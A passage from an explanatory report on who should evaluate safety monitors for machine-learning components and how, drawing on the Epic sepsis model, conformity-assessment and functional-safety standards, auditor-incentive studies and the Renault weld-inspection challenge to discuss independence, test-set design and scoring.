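All five outside figures are lower, though the difference for deterioration is tiny. Some of the other gaps may reflect which patients the outsiders chose to study. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool covered only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73, while the third covered more than 215,000 older adults and found 0.82. Results also varied widely between hospitals. In one network of nine, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Besides differences between patients, Patel and colleagues mention overfitting, changes over time and how hospitals set up the tools as possible causes, but their data cannot separate these.

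In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model that hospitals can adjust to their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for this version, based on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results broadly confirmed the developer's. On the same patients, the first version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, which overlaps with Epic's original claim and shows again how much the result depends on the hospital and the definition. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

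Even the new version raises many false alarms. With the threshold set for a recall of 60%, precision per hospital encounter was 13% to 26%. The researchers also scored each prediction separately by whether sepsis began within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to evaluate or silence 21 to 35 alerts for every case found.

The 60% recall also depends on which patients are counted. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour with no blood count available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The model gave no usable warning for them, and counting them as misses would reduce recall there from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the scores the model is meant to produce, but a hospital that wants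 to know what share of sepsis cases the system will catch needs the lower figure.

The sepsis model is not a safety monitor, because it predicts an illness and does not monitor another model. The size of the gap therefore can't be transferred to factories, but the way it arose is more relevant. Epic validated a product at a few sites with its own definition of success, and customers elsewhere got different results. A supplier that sells the same monitor to 20 plants would be in a similar position, whereas the Renault monitor's developers worked with the plant's own pictures. Hospitals can also check such claims more easily, because their records usually show later who had sepsis. A factory may never discover that its system passed a bad weld unless someone inspects the weld again.

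### What a bad result costs the developer

A developer who finds a serious fault has to delay the product, pay for more work or risk losing the sale. These consequences can influence a test even when nobody commits fraud. For example, developers may look harder for mistakes in the test after a bad result than after a good one, or stop testing once the figures are satisfactory.

There is little direct evidence that developers evaluate their own safety monitors too favourably, but Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, measured a related effect in nine tools that psychiatrists and prison staff use to judge whether a person is likely to offend again. The tools' designers can earn money from manuals, training and work as expert witnesses, and good results help their careers. The analysis covered 104 samples of people, of which designers had studied 12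 and independent researchers 92.

The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a high-risk rating among people who later offended with the odds among those who did not. A tool that cannot distinguish the two groups has a ratio of 1. The ratio averaged 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. None of the 25 studies that involved a tool's designer or translator disclosed that involvement as a conflict of interest.

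These averages do not prove that money or ambition caused the difference. Designers may use their own tools more skilfully, and the two groups of studies covered different tools and outcomes. Three-quarters of the designers' samples concerned only violent offences, compared with 42% of the independent samples. One earlier review had found an effect and two had found none. Of those two, one was by co-authors of two of the tools, and the other was part of a thesis supervised by designers of other tools. Singh and colleagues also criticise the statistical methods of both. Their study is good evidence that results from developers and outsiders can differ considerably, but weaker evidence about the reason.

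### What the developer does better

The developer's own tests still have value. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, a 2025 review, notes that developers often take part in early studies because they know the instrument best. In their benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues had to work out thresholds that the monitors' inventors could have supplied. Without such knowledge, an outsider may set up a good monitor badly and then reject it.

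The developer also has data that a laboratory lacks, including pictures from past failures, and can run a test after every change. The National Academies argue that systems in changing environments need a continuous process of detecting new situations, collecting data and retraining. A laboratory that tests the monitor once can't provide that process. It also might not know which hazards matter in a particular plant. Renault's staff, who worked with the weld monitor's developers, would know which types of seam are most critical to safety. A laboratory with experience of cameras but not of welding might give all the seams equal weight.

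Outside tests and the developer's work can support each other. Hospital researchers documented the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model, but Epic had the means to build a better one.

### What a separate in-house team could solve

A company could assign testing to a team that had no part in building the monitor. This would almost completely solve the problem of data reuse if the team kept its test pictures secret from the developers and replaced them after use. Who employs the team makes little difference to this problem.

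A separate team within the company would share fewer of the developers' assumptions, and the National Academies' advice on separate verifiers does not require them to work for another company. But colleagues tend to rely on the same hazard analysis and the same experience of past failures. Someone who has seen monitors fail in other plants may think of faults that nobody in the company would. To use that experience, the outsider needs a contract that lets them choose what to test. The published results give no sign that LNE tested anything beyond the developers' list.

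The choice of measure is harder to settle inside the company, because managers can decide which of the team's figures customers see. The Michigan researchers had their own patient records and could apply a definition that Epic had not chosen. A factory could do something similar by agreeing on the measure with the supplier before the test, but someone outside the supplier would still need to confirm the result.

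Incentives are the problem that a separate in-house test team addresses least. Even if the testers are honest and careful, their employer still loses money from a delay and can overrule them or leave a bad result unpublished. This is the clearest reason to use an outside body, although a laboratory that depends on the developer for future work also has a financial interest in the result.

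## What makes an evaluator independent?

Standards differ in what they mean by "independent". In conformity assessment standards, an independent evaluator is one that the supplier does not control. In functional safety, which deals with equipment that prevents accidents, there are grades of independence, and even the highest does not always require an evaluator from another company. Both sets of rules allow the supplier to choose and pay the evaluator, although a field experiment in India suggests that this arrangement can make the results unreliable.

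### First, second and third parties

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the current edition of the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, distinguishes assessments by who carries them out:

- A first-party assessment is the work of whoever provides the product. The developer of the warehouse monitor carries one out when it tests its own monitor.
- A second-party assessment is the work of someone with a user interest in the product, such as the company that will run the vehicles.
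- A third-party assessment is the work of someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

These definitions depend on who controls the assessment, so if the developer hires an outside consultant and directs the work, the assessment is still first-party. User interest covers more than buying and using the product. The standard's examples include consumer groups and regulators that enforce consumer protection law, so a government inspector may count as a second party, although most people would call such an inspector independent.

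Users are excluded because their interests can differ from those of the people the monitor protects, even though a buyer has good reason to find out that a monitor is bad. For example, a warehouse operator that loses money whenever a vehicle stops might accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms, a trade-off that the workers in the aisles might reject.

The 2020 edition was the first to define independence and impartiality. It defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A laboratory that earns most of its income from one supplier of monitors may be independent, because the supplier cannot give it orders, but it has a strong financial reason not to be impartial.

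### Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation

Testing means determining a product's characteristics by a set procedure. A laboratory that runs 10,000 pictures through the warehouse monitor and measures a recall of 93% has tested it, but has not necessarily judged whether 93% is enough. Inspection includes that judgement, so an inspector might examine the hazard analysis, the camera mountings and the test results to decide whether the installation meets its requirements.

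Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product meets stated requirements. When the supplier makes the same statement, ISO calls it a declaration. Neither statement by itself provides a contractual or legal guarantee.

Accreditation applies to the evaluator. It is a third party's confirmation that a laboratory, inspection body or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities. Each kind of body has its own standard:

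| Kind of body | Standard | Current edition | Possible result for the warehouse monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | 2017 | Measured precision and recall |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | 2026 | A finding on whether the installation meets its requirements |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | 2012 | A certificate for the product |

Buyers will see certificates for two editions of the inspection standard for some time. The new edition appeared on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to move to it, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a notice from the British accreditation body UKAS.

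Accreditation also covers only the activities listed in its scope. For example, A2LA's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17065:2012* (2025) confirms that a certifier in Florida meets the requirements of telecommunications authorities in the United States, Canada and elsewhere, which would be little help to someone buying a safety monitor. A buyer therefore needs to read the scope as well as the certificate.

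### Inspectors inside the supplier's company

An inspection body can be accredited without being a third party. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 divided inspection bodies into types A, B and C. Type A bodies were independent of everyone involved. Type B bodies belonged to a company and inspected only for that company, while type C bodies could also inspect for others. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from the Australian accreditor, explains that the new edition keeps type A and combines types B and C as "non-A".

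A type A body may not design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, or similar competing items. It also may not belong to a company that does. It can share an owner with such a company only if the owner cannot influence the outcome of an inspection. A contract that gives such a company authority over the inspection body would also disqualify it.

The rules for non-A bodies are weaker. The company must separate responsibility for inspection from its other work, and the same person may not both design and inspect an item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it and the results do not suffer. After the transition, "non-A" could describe either a plant's own inspection department or a vendor that inspects its customers' products, whereas buyers could tell these apart by the old letters.

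Both types of inspection body have to resist commercial and financial pressure. Neither may pay its staff in a way that influences results, so an inspector can't receive a bonus for every monitor that passes. But the inspection body can still take its fee from the company whose monitor it inspects, and that company can choose a different body next time.

### Grades of independence in functional safety

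IEC 61508-1, a general standard for electronic safety systems, requires a functional safety assessment, in which someone judges whether a system achieves the safety its developers claim. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains that this should be a series of assessments during the project, not one audit at the end. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has an interest in promoting them, but the requirement is in the standard.

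The current edition, from 2010, defines three grades of independence. An independent person has not done the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it, but may work in the same department. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for the work. An independent organisation is separate in its management and other resources.

The required grade depends on how much harm a failure could do or on the safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 4. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from a maker of industrial control systems, reproduces the table for SILs. A second table in the standard uses consequences, and its grades rise in the same steps:

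| Possible consequence | SIL | Minimum grade for a familiar design | Grade for a new or complex design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Person | Person |
| Serious permanent injury or one death | 2 | Person | Department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Department | Organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Organisation | Organisation |

The grade of independence depends on the SIL while engineers design and build the electronics and software, and on the possible consequence in the other phases, such as hazard analysis, installation and operation.

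The last column applies when a company has little experience with similar designs, or when the design or technology is new or especially complex. A monitor that learns from data will usually meet at least one of these conditions. If the warehouse monitor were part of a SIL 2 safety function, a colleague from the same department would probably not be independent enough to assess it. At SIL 3, a separate organisation would probably have to assess it. Intertek warns that many companies notice the independence requirement late in a project, when the assessors already work in the development team.

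The separate organisation can still belong to the same company. A note in IEC 61508-1 allows a company to use its own specialists at the highest grade if their management and resources are separate from the developers'. A large manufacturer's central safety institute might qualify, although its assessment would be first-party under ISO/IEC 17000.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has similar grades for what it calls confirmation measures. These are reviews of important documents, audits of the development process and an assessment of the safety achieved. The grades run from I0 to I3:

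- At I0 the measure is only a recommendation, but if the company carries it out, someone other than the author of the work has to do it.
- At I1 the measure is compulsory, and again someone other than the author has to do it.
- At I2 the reviewer must come from outside the team and report to a different direct superior.
- At I3 the reviewer must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

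The standard grades hazards from A to D, with D the most serious. The functional safety assessment requires I3 for grade D, I2 for grade C and I0 for grade B. A review of the hazard analysis always requires I3, probably because a mistake there would lower the requirements for everything that follows.

Release authority matters because it comes with a deadline. Suppose the manager who has to start production in May also supervises the person assessing the monitor. If the assessor finds in April that the monitor misses crouching workers, both of them have a problem. An assessor who reports to someone with no responsibility for the launch is under less pressure to call the finding minor. I3 does not require the assessor to work for a separate company either.

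IEC's draft revision of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) sets minimum grades of independence for verification and validation as well as for audit and assessment. Voting on the new edition closes on 13 November 2026, according to a later IEC notice. For machinery, the current version of IEC 62061, which IEC published in March 2026, also includes requirements for independence in verifying and validating software.

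The IEC 61508-1 draft applies in full to class I artificial intelligence software, which engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards. Class II software must also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. Suitable methods are lacking for class III algorithms, and the draft applies only to the hardware that runs them. A developer can use IEC 61508-1 to decide who should assess a monitor that applies a fixed brightness rule. A learned monitor might fall into class II or III, and if it is in class III, the developer could not rely on the standard for that decision.

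### What keeps a paid outsider honest?

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories have to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half of them, selected at random, came under new rules:

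1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool and not from the plant.
3. Other technicians returned to some of the plants, also selected at random, and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on how accurate the reports were.

Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

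Random selection makes this strong evidence that the new rules caused the improvement. But the rules were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as who paid the auditors, since an auditor paid from a central pool could still save effort by inventing readings.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to safety monitors. A developer trying to sell a monitor needs a favorable report, as the Gujarat factories did, but a factory that hires a laboratory before buying a monitor has reason to want an accurate one, because the monitor's failures will affect it. A laboratory's result is also harder to check than a pollution reading. A technician can measure the same chimney again, but two honest laboratories can report different recalls for the same monitor if they disagree about which pictures need an alarm.

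Some of the rules would still be easy to copy. An insurer or trade association could collect fees from developers and choose the laboratory, and a second laboratory could repeat a small part of each test with the same pictures and definitions. Random assignment would be harder if only a few laboratories can test monitors.

### An auditor that a manufacturer deceived

An evaluator can also fail without any sign of corruption. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. The German company TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body under EU law, had approved its quality system. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, and in 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison.

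A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. According to the 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in her case, TÜV made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, and in that time it never inspected business records or had the implants tested. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

The Court held that EU law at the time did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but a body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all necessary steps to find out. French courts have reached conflicting decisions on whether TÜV Rheinland was negligent. The EU has since required surprise audits of manufacturers of such devices at least once every five years.

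TÜV Rheinland did not make or use the implants, and its formal independence from PIP was not at issue in the case. But it relied on what PIP chose to show it, and PIP knew when to hide the rest. A laboratory could be misled in the same way if the developer of a monitor selected all the test pictures or supplied a special version of the software for the test.

### A laboratory in the developer's research programme

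LNE could be a third party despite being in the same programme as the weld monitor's developers, because programme partners do not necessarily control one another. Renault, not LNE, would use the monitor. On these facts, LNE's description of itself as an independent third party is defensible.

There is more doubt about LNE's impartiality, because a programme that develops tools for trustworthy AI benefits when its tools do well, and so do its partners. The contract between the partners would show whether the developers had any control over the evaluation, such as the power to veto a test or stop LNE from publishing a bad result. If LNE could choose its tests and publish without their approval, belonging to the programme would matter much less.

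### A component vendor with an accredited laboratory

NVIDIA supplies computers and software for robots and driverless vehicles, and runs an inspection laboratory called Halos for companies that build on them. ANAB (2026), an American accreditor, announced the laboratory's accreditation for the safety of robots and similar systems as an advance in "independent assurance". But ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) describes the laboratory as a "Type C (second party) body".

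The certificate is the better guide to NVIDIA's role. Although ANAB is a third party when it assesses how NVIDIA runs the laboratory, NVIDIA is not a third party when it inspects a robot that contains its own components. Under the 2026 edition of the inspection standard, the laboratory would be "non-A" for this work because NVIDIA supplies part of the item it inspects, and a future certificate might show the vendor's role less clearly.

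The scope of the accreditation has 11 entries, all of which use document review as the method. Most require conformity with NVIDIA's own rules, which are based on public standards such as IEC 61508. One entry covers AI in safety functions and refers directly to published documents on AI safety. ANAB (2025) had already extended the scope to industrial uses, including factory automation. However, no entry includes running a monitor on test pictures and counting its misses.

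On its website, NVIDIA describes the assessments as impartial and calls the programme "Halos Certification". As ISO/IEC 17000 defines the term, only a third party can certify a product, so the name is misleading. But NVIDIA also explains that the inspection mainly checks whether customers have integrated its components correctly, and that outside agencies can use the reports when they certify the final system.

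This is a sensible use of the laboratory, because NVIDIA's experts know the company's safety manuals and may notice a wrong setting that an outsider would overlook. They are less likely to find a fault in NVIDIA's requirements, because they check against those requirements. NVIDIA also benefits when its customers' products reach the market, although an accident would damage its reputation too.

### A certifier that also sells advice

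A certifier that helps design a monitor and then certifies it has to judge its own advice. ISO/IEC 17065 therefore prohibits certifiers from consulting for their clients. A separate company in the same group may do so, as long as this does not compromise the certifier's impartiality. Employees of the certifier who have advised on a product must also stay out of the certification decision for a set period, often two years.

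Certifiers can still explain the requirements and their findings, but it is not always clear where explanation ends and design advice begins. If a certifier tells the developer of the warehouse monitor that the monitor catches only 60% of the errors involving crouching workers, it is reporting a finding. If the certifier also recommends a lower alarm threshold, it has helped to design the next version.

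Intertek offers to help companies plan their functional safety assessments, to review their readiness as a project progresses, and to act as the independent organisation at SIL 3 and above. Planning an assessment is different from designing the product, and Intertek does not suggest that the same people would do both for one client. But a readiness review can easily lead to design suggestions, so a buyer who relies on the final assessment could ask who took part in the earlier reviews and what they recommended.

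### An outside laboratory with only the developer's data

A laboratory with no connection to the developer may still receive all its test pictures from the developer. ISO allows one organisation to select the samples and another to test them, so the result can count as a third-party test. The laboratory can vouch for the measurement, but not for whether the pictures represent the warehouse.

For example, suppose the component makes two kinds of error. The monitor catches 95% of the ordinary ones, but only 40% of those that involve unusual postures, such as crouching. In the warehouse, 20% of errors involve unusual postures. In the developer's test set, only 2% do, because most of its pictures show people walking or standing.

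1. With the developer's pictures, the laboratory measures a recall of 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.939, or about 94%.
2. In the warehouse, the recall is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.84, or 84%.

The monitor therefore misses 16% of errors in use, more than two and a half times the 6% the laboratory reported. Nobody lied or miscalculated. Testing more of the developer's pictures would not help, because the laboratory would only measure the 94% more precisely.

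ISO/IEC 17025 addresses this by requiring disclosure. If the customer supplied the sample, the laboratory must state that its results apply to the sample as received. It must also identify any information from the customer and add a disclaimer if that information could affect the validity of the results. A careful reader would then know that the 94% applies only to the developer's pictures, but could not tell how much conditions in the warehouse differ from them. To find out, the laboratory would have to collect its own pictures there, or draw them at random from the vehicles' complete recordings, including any the developer had discarded.

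## What does an evaluation laboratory check?

An evaluation laboratory checks whether the monitor raises alarms on the right pictures and whether an alarm makes the machine safe in time. Running the monitor on test pictures checks only the first. Marliere, Habib and colleagues, in *Evidence to be provided on the development process*, a report from a French project on automated vehicles, warn that a performance test alone does not prove a system safe. Auditors also have to examine the design and the safety concept behind it.

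Much of the laboratory's work comes before the first test, when it has to agree with its client on what the monitor should achieve, which dangers the monitor should protect against and how much of the system the laboratory may see.

### Agreeing on the claim

No laboratory can test a claim as vague as "the monitor detects unreliable outputs". For the warehouse vehicle, a testable claim might read:

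- The claim applies indoors, within the stated ranges of lighting and speed.
- When the component overlooks a person within 5 metres, the monitor raises an alarm in at least 95% of cases.
- The alarm reaches the controller within 0.1 seconds.
- There are no more than two false alarms per hour of driving.

The monitor checks ten pictures a second, or 36,000 an hour, so a limit of two false alarms an hour allows a false alarm on only one picture in 18,000.

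The limits should come from the danger, not from what the monitor achieves. Kurzidem and colleagues started with a risk assessment of their robot arm, which led them to require that a forceful collision with a person be improbable. They divided this requirement into sub-goals and set a sufficiently low limit, taken from machinery standards, on how often the detector may overlook people. They found it difficult to derive the model's requirements from those for the whole machine, and expect developers to refine the requirements over several rounds. If no remedy works, their method allows developers to renegotiate a requirement. That is reasonable during development, but a laboratory should keep the limits fixed during a test and accept a later change only if the hazard analysis supports it.

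Many developers don't know what limit to set for a monitor. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, mainly from the car and telecommunications industries. Five had trouble defining metrics and limits for a monitor. Some also found it unclear how a model's confidence score relates to correct behaviour, which matters because many monitors raise an alarm when that score is low.

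Standards offer little help in choosing pass marks. The ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety describes methods but sets no pass marks. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts. The first contains requirements for AI inside safety functions and for non-AI safety functions that protect people from AI systems, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The second part contains guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and the third contains examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

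UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for driverless vehicles, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence, and an independent assessment of that argument. It doesn't set a minimum recall for a monitor, so the developer has to justify the minimum it chooses and the assessor has to judge that justification.

### Reviewing the operating conditions and the hazards

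The laboratory next reads the operational design domain (ODD) and checks its assumptions. Kurzidem and colleagues recorded a limit and any assumptions for each ODD entry. They left out mechanical loads and assumed that other safety measures deal with vibration. At Renault, however, vibration of the production line reportedly blurred pictures. A laboratory could test such an assumption by measuring how much the camera shakes while the machines run.

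The hazard analysis lists what could hurt someone, and the test pictures should match it. ISO/IEC suggests four questions, which the laboratory could apply to the crouching worker in the warehouse:

1. Does the test set contain crouching workers at all?
2. Does it cover the reasonable variations, such as workers seen from behind, in dark clothing or half hidden by a pallet?
3. Are there enough of these pictures, and do they differ enough from one another?
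4. Does the result stay the same after a change that a person would consider irrelevant, such as moving the camera by a few centimetres?

These questions are harder to answer when the requirements are vague. Six of the people Heyn and colleagues interviewed said that requirements for the variety or completeness of data were missing. One had instructions to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. A laboratory can settle this by specifying the number of pictures for each condition before anyone collects them.

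The hazard analysis may also be incomplete. Kurzidem and colleagues recommend a library of conditions known to cause errors, which developers can reuse in other projects. A laboratory could build one too, if its contracts allow it to reuse what it learns in each plant.

### Settling access

What the laboratory can discover depends on what it can see. Suppose the warehouse monitor misses 60% of the errors that involve crouching workers.

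With access only to **inputs and outputs**, the laboratory supplies pictures and records the component's boxes and the monitor's alarms. This is enough to find and measure the weakness, but not to explain it. The laboratory needs the boxes because without them it can only compare the alarms with picture quality, as LNE did at Renault.

With access to **internal signals**, the laboratory can also read the score that the monitor compares with its alarm threshold. If the score rises for crouching workers but stays just below the threshold, lowering the threshold may solve the problem, though it would also cause more false alarms. If the score does not rise at all, changing the threshold will not help.

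If a laboratory has access to the model and the training data, it can look for the cause of a failure. It might find that the training pictures contain no crouching workers, or that the component and the monitor learned from the same pictures and so have the same gap. It can also check whether the developer used any of the test pictures for training.

A laboratory with more access still needs to run the basic test, since a well-designed monitor can perform badly. But a laboratory that can see only the monitor's inputs and outputs has to rely on the developer's word for much of the design, and should state this in its report.

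Sometimes the developer can't grant more access. Four of the practitioners in the study by Heyn and colleagues could see only the model's inputs and outputs. One said this was because a supplier would not reveal the details. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, also write that companies building autonomous systems from bought components often receive neither the network's training data nor its architecture and weights.

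Heyn and colleagues recommend against restrictive protection of intellectual property. A supplier with a valuable model may not accept this, but it might show a laboratory details that it withholds from customers. For road vehicles, Marliere and colleagues expect manufacturers to disclose the system's functions and limits, its architecture and signals, and the safety concept. If any of this information is confidential, the audit plan includes special clauses that also bind the supervising authority.

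### Preparing the test pictures

The simplest way to get a fair test set is to draw pictures at random from everything the camera recorded. This sample represents normal operation but contains few rare cases. If one picture in 1,000 shows a crouching worker, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about ten. ISO/IEC therefore considers it appropriate to include more cases of rare events with serious consequences. The laboratory can collect several hundred extra pictures of crouching workers, but it should report the results on them separately, because if they are mixed with the random sample, the overall figure no longer represents normal operation.

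Somebody also has to label each picture with the right answer, and even a careful person makes mistakes. These matter most where defects are rare, as a calculation for the weld line shows:

1. Of 10,000 pictures, 1.4% or 140 show defective welds and 9,860 show sound ones.
2. Suppose one person recognises every defective weld but wrongly labels 1% of the sound ones as defective. That adds about 99 wrong labels.
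3. The set now has 239 pictures labelled "defective", and 41% of these labels are wrong.
4. If a second person labels the pictures independently and makes mistakes at the same rate, both will wrongly label only about one sound weld as defective. They will disagree on about 195 others, which a third person can decide.

In practice, the improvement will be smaller, because two people often make the same mistake when a picture is ambiguous. But the share of pictures on which they disagree is also useful. If trained inspectors disagree on 5% of the welds, a difference of one percentage point between two monitors may mean very little.

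The laboratory should also keep all pictures of the same object in the same set, either tuning or test. Suppose there are three photographs of each Renault weld, and the developer randomly assigns 20% of all photographs to the test set and the rest to the tuning set. For any test photograph, the probability that at least one of the other two is in the tuning set is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. A model could then do well on the test by recognising particular welds, without having learned to judge welds in general. The warehouse camera takes ten nearly identical pictures a second, so the laboratory should assign whole recordings or even whole days to one set.

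Artificially degraded pictures can cover conditions that are rare or dangerous, but a monitor that detects blur added by software may not detect real blur. ISO/IEC recommends checking simulated data against reality before relying on it. A laboratory could stop the production line, photograph the same welds with the camera still and with it shaking, and compare the monitor's alarms on these pictures with its alarms on artificially blurred ones.

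### The 2025 weld-inspection challenge

The Confiance.ai challenge on Renault's welds shows how an organiser can turn a requirement into test data and a score. Each entrant's component had to classify welds as sound, defective or unknown. The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* sets out seven steps. For OOD detection, which is the recognition of unsuitable pictures, they work roughly as follows:

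1. **Behaviour:** the component should recognise when a picture does not allow a reliable assessment.
2. **Data needed:** the test needs both suitable and unsuitable pictures.
3. **Selection:** the organisers searched the existing pictures by hand for extreme blur, bad lighting and hidden welds. They made other pictures unsuitable with software that added blur, abnormal brightness, false colours, or noise with dead pixels.
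4. **Validation:** the organisers have to make sure that the pictures are reliable and representative.
5. **Criterion:** a picture is suitable if the weld is "sufficiently visible".
6. **Measure:** each component receives one AUC for the real pictures and one for the artificial ones.
7. **Combination:** the real pictures count for 70% of the OOD result and the artificial ones for 30%.

Giving more weight to the real pictures is sensible, since they are closer to what the camera will record. The criterion is weaker, because the model may still fail on a weld that a person can see clearly. The protocol also does not mention a second person checking the hand-picked pictures.

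The artificial robustness tests, which check whether the component still works under moderate changes, have similar problems. The organisers set the limits for blur and brightness by eye, stopping when the weld was no longer visible. They rotated the pictures by up to 30 degrees, although the foundation's description of the use case allows only 10. A component that works well within the stated conditions could therefore lose points for failing outside them. The organisers also shifted pictures by up to 20 pixels regardless of resolution, which is 1% of the width of a large picture but 2% of the width of a small one.

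For the weld verdicts, the protocol assigns a cost to each combination of weld and answer:

| | Verdict: defective | Verdict: sound | Verdict: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective weld | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Sound weld | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

Passing a defective weld costs 100 times as much as rejecting a sound one. The costs also imply how certain a component should be before it passes a weld. If p is the probability that the weld is defective, the average costs are:

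- 3,000p + 0.4(1 − p) for the verdict "sound"
- 41p + 20(1 − p) for "unknown"
- 26.4p + 30(1 − p) for "defective"

"Sound" is the cheapest verdict only if p is below about 0.66%, and "defective" is the cheapest only if p is above about 41%. Between these values, the component should answer "unknown" and let the operator judge the weld. About 1.4% of the pictures in the foundation's data show defective welds, so a component that learned nothing from a picture should answer "unknown", because 1.4% lies between the two thresholds.

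The calculation leaves out the protocol's different weights for three types of seam, but it shows that the cost matrix contains a safety decision. If passing a defective weld cost 300 instead of 3,000, a component could pass welds with a defect probability of up to about 7%. A laboratory should therefore ask who chose the costs and how they relate to the hazard analysis.

### What a single score can hide

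The challenge combined six results into one score, with these weights:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Performance on normal pictures | 0.30 |
| Robustness to moderate changes | 0.25 |
| OOD detection | 0.20 |
| Quality of the stated uncertainty | 0.15 |
| Performance on new types of weld | 0.05 |
| Handling of gradual change | 0.05 |

A component with no marks for OOD detection would still score 80 out of 100 if it had full marks in the other five categories. Its actual score would be slightly lower, because half of the result for gradual change also depends on recognising unsuitable pictures. The total would look respectable even though a factory that wanted a monitor could hardly use the component.

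Good results can also cancel bad ones in the total score. A gain of 0.20 in robustness offsets a loss of 0.25 in OOD detection. Within OOD detection, a monitor could handle blur and darkness well but fail on every hidden weld, and the average would show only a moderate weakness. ISO/IEC and Kurzidem and colleagues both warn that combined metrics can obscure dangerous errors, and the latter recommend absolute numbers of misses and false alarms. A single score is practical for picking a contest winner, but a safety assessment needs a minimum for each category and each serious hazard.

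The organisers did check whether their score ranked components sensibly. They wrote result files for imaginary components and ran these through the scoring system:

| Imaginary component | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No errors | 100 |
| 0.5–1% classification errors, 1% OOD errors | about 95–99 |
| 2.5–5% classification errors, 5% OOD errors | about 90 |
| Always answers "unknown" | about 10 |
| Always answers "sound" | very low |
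| Always answers "defective" | very low |
| Answers at random | very low |

The check takes little effort and can expose serious mistakes, such as a score that rewards a component for always answering "sound". After a warm-up round, the organisers changed their main performance measure from precision to one that combines precision and recall. They also enlarged one test set in which defective welds had distorted the scores.

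However, these imaginary components were either generally good or obviously useless. A laboratory could add one with a single dangerous fault, such as passing every defect on the most critical seam, and see whether the score falls far enough. Someone should also recalculate the score from the written rules, because the protocol's text gives defective welds a weight of 0.8 in one part of the uncertainty result, but its formula gives them 0.2. A component without errors would get the same score either way, so testing one could not reveal the contradiction.

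### Running the tests

Before the first run, the laboratory should record which versions of the component and the monitor it received, so that a buyer can later check that the plant uses the same ones. It should run at least part of the test on the same type of computer as the plant's. ISO/IEC notes that physical tests can reveal effects that are difficult to simulate, such as hardware delays.

A monitor that uses recent images must be tested on complete recordings in the right order. Given 10,000 unrelated pictures, a check for people who suddenly vanish would raise alarms almost at random. The laboratory should also record the time of each alarm, since labelling each picture "alarm" or "no alarm" does not show whether the alarm came early enough.

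### Inspecting the design

Kaakai and Raffi list five principles that industrial companies in the Confiance.ai programme agreed on for monitors:

- The monitor should detect all anomalies while keeping false alarms to a minimum.
- Its sophistication should match how critical the monitored function is.
- It should be "smart" enough to manage complexity and performance problems.
- It should not share a dangerous common-mode failure with the component.
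- It should not itself create an unacceptable risk to safety or security.

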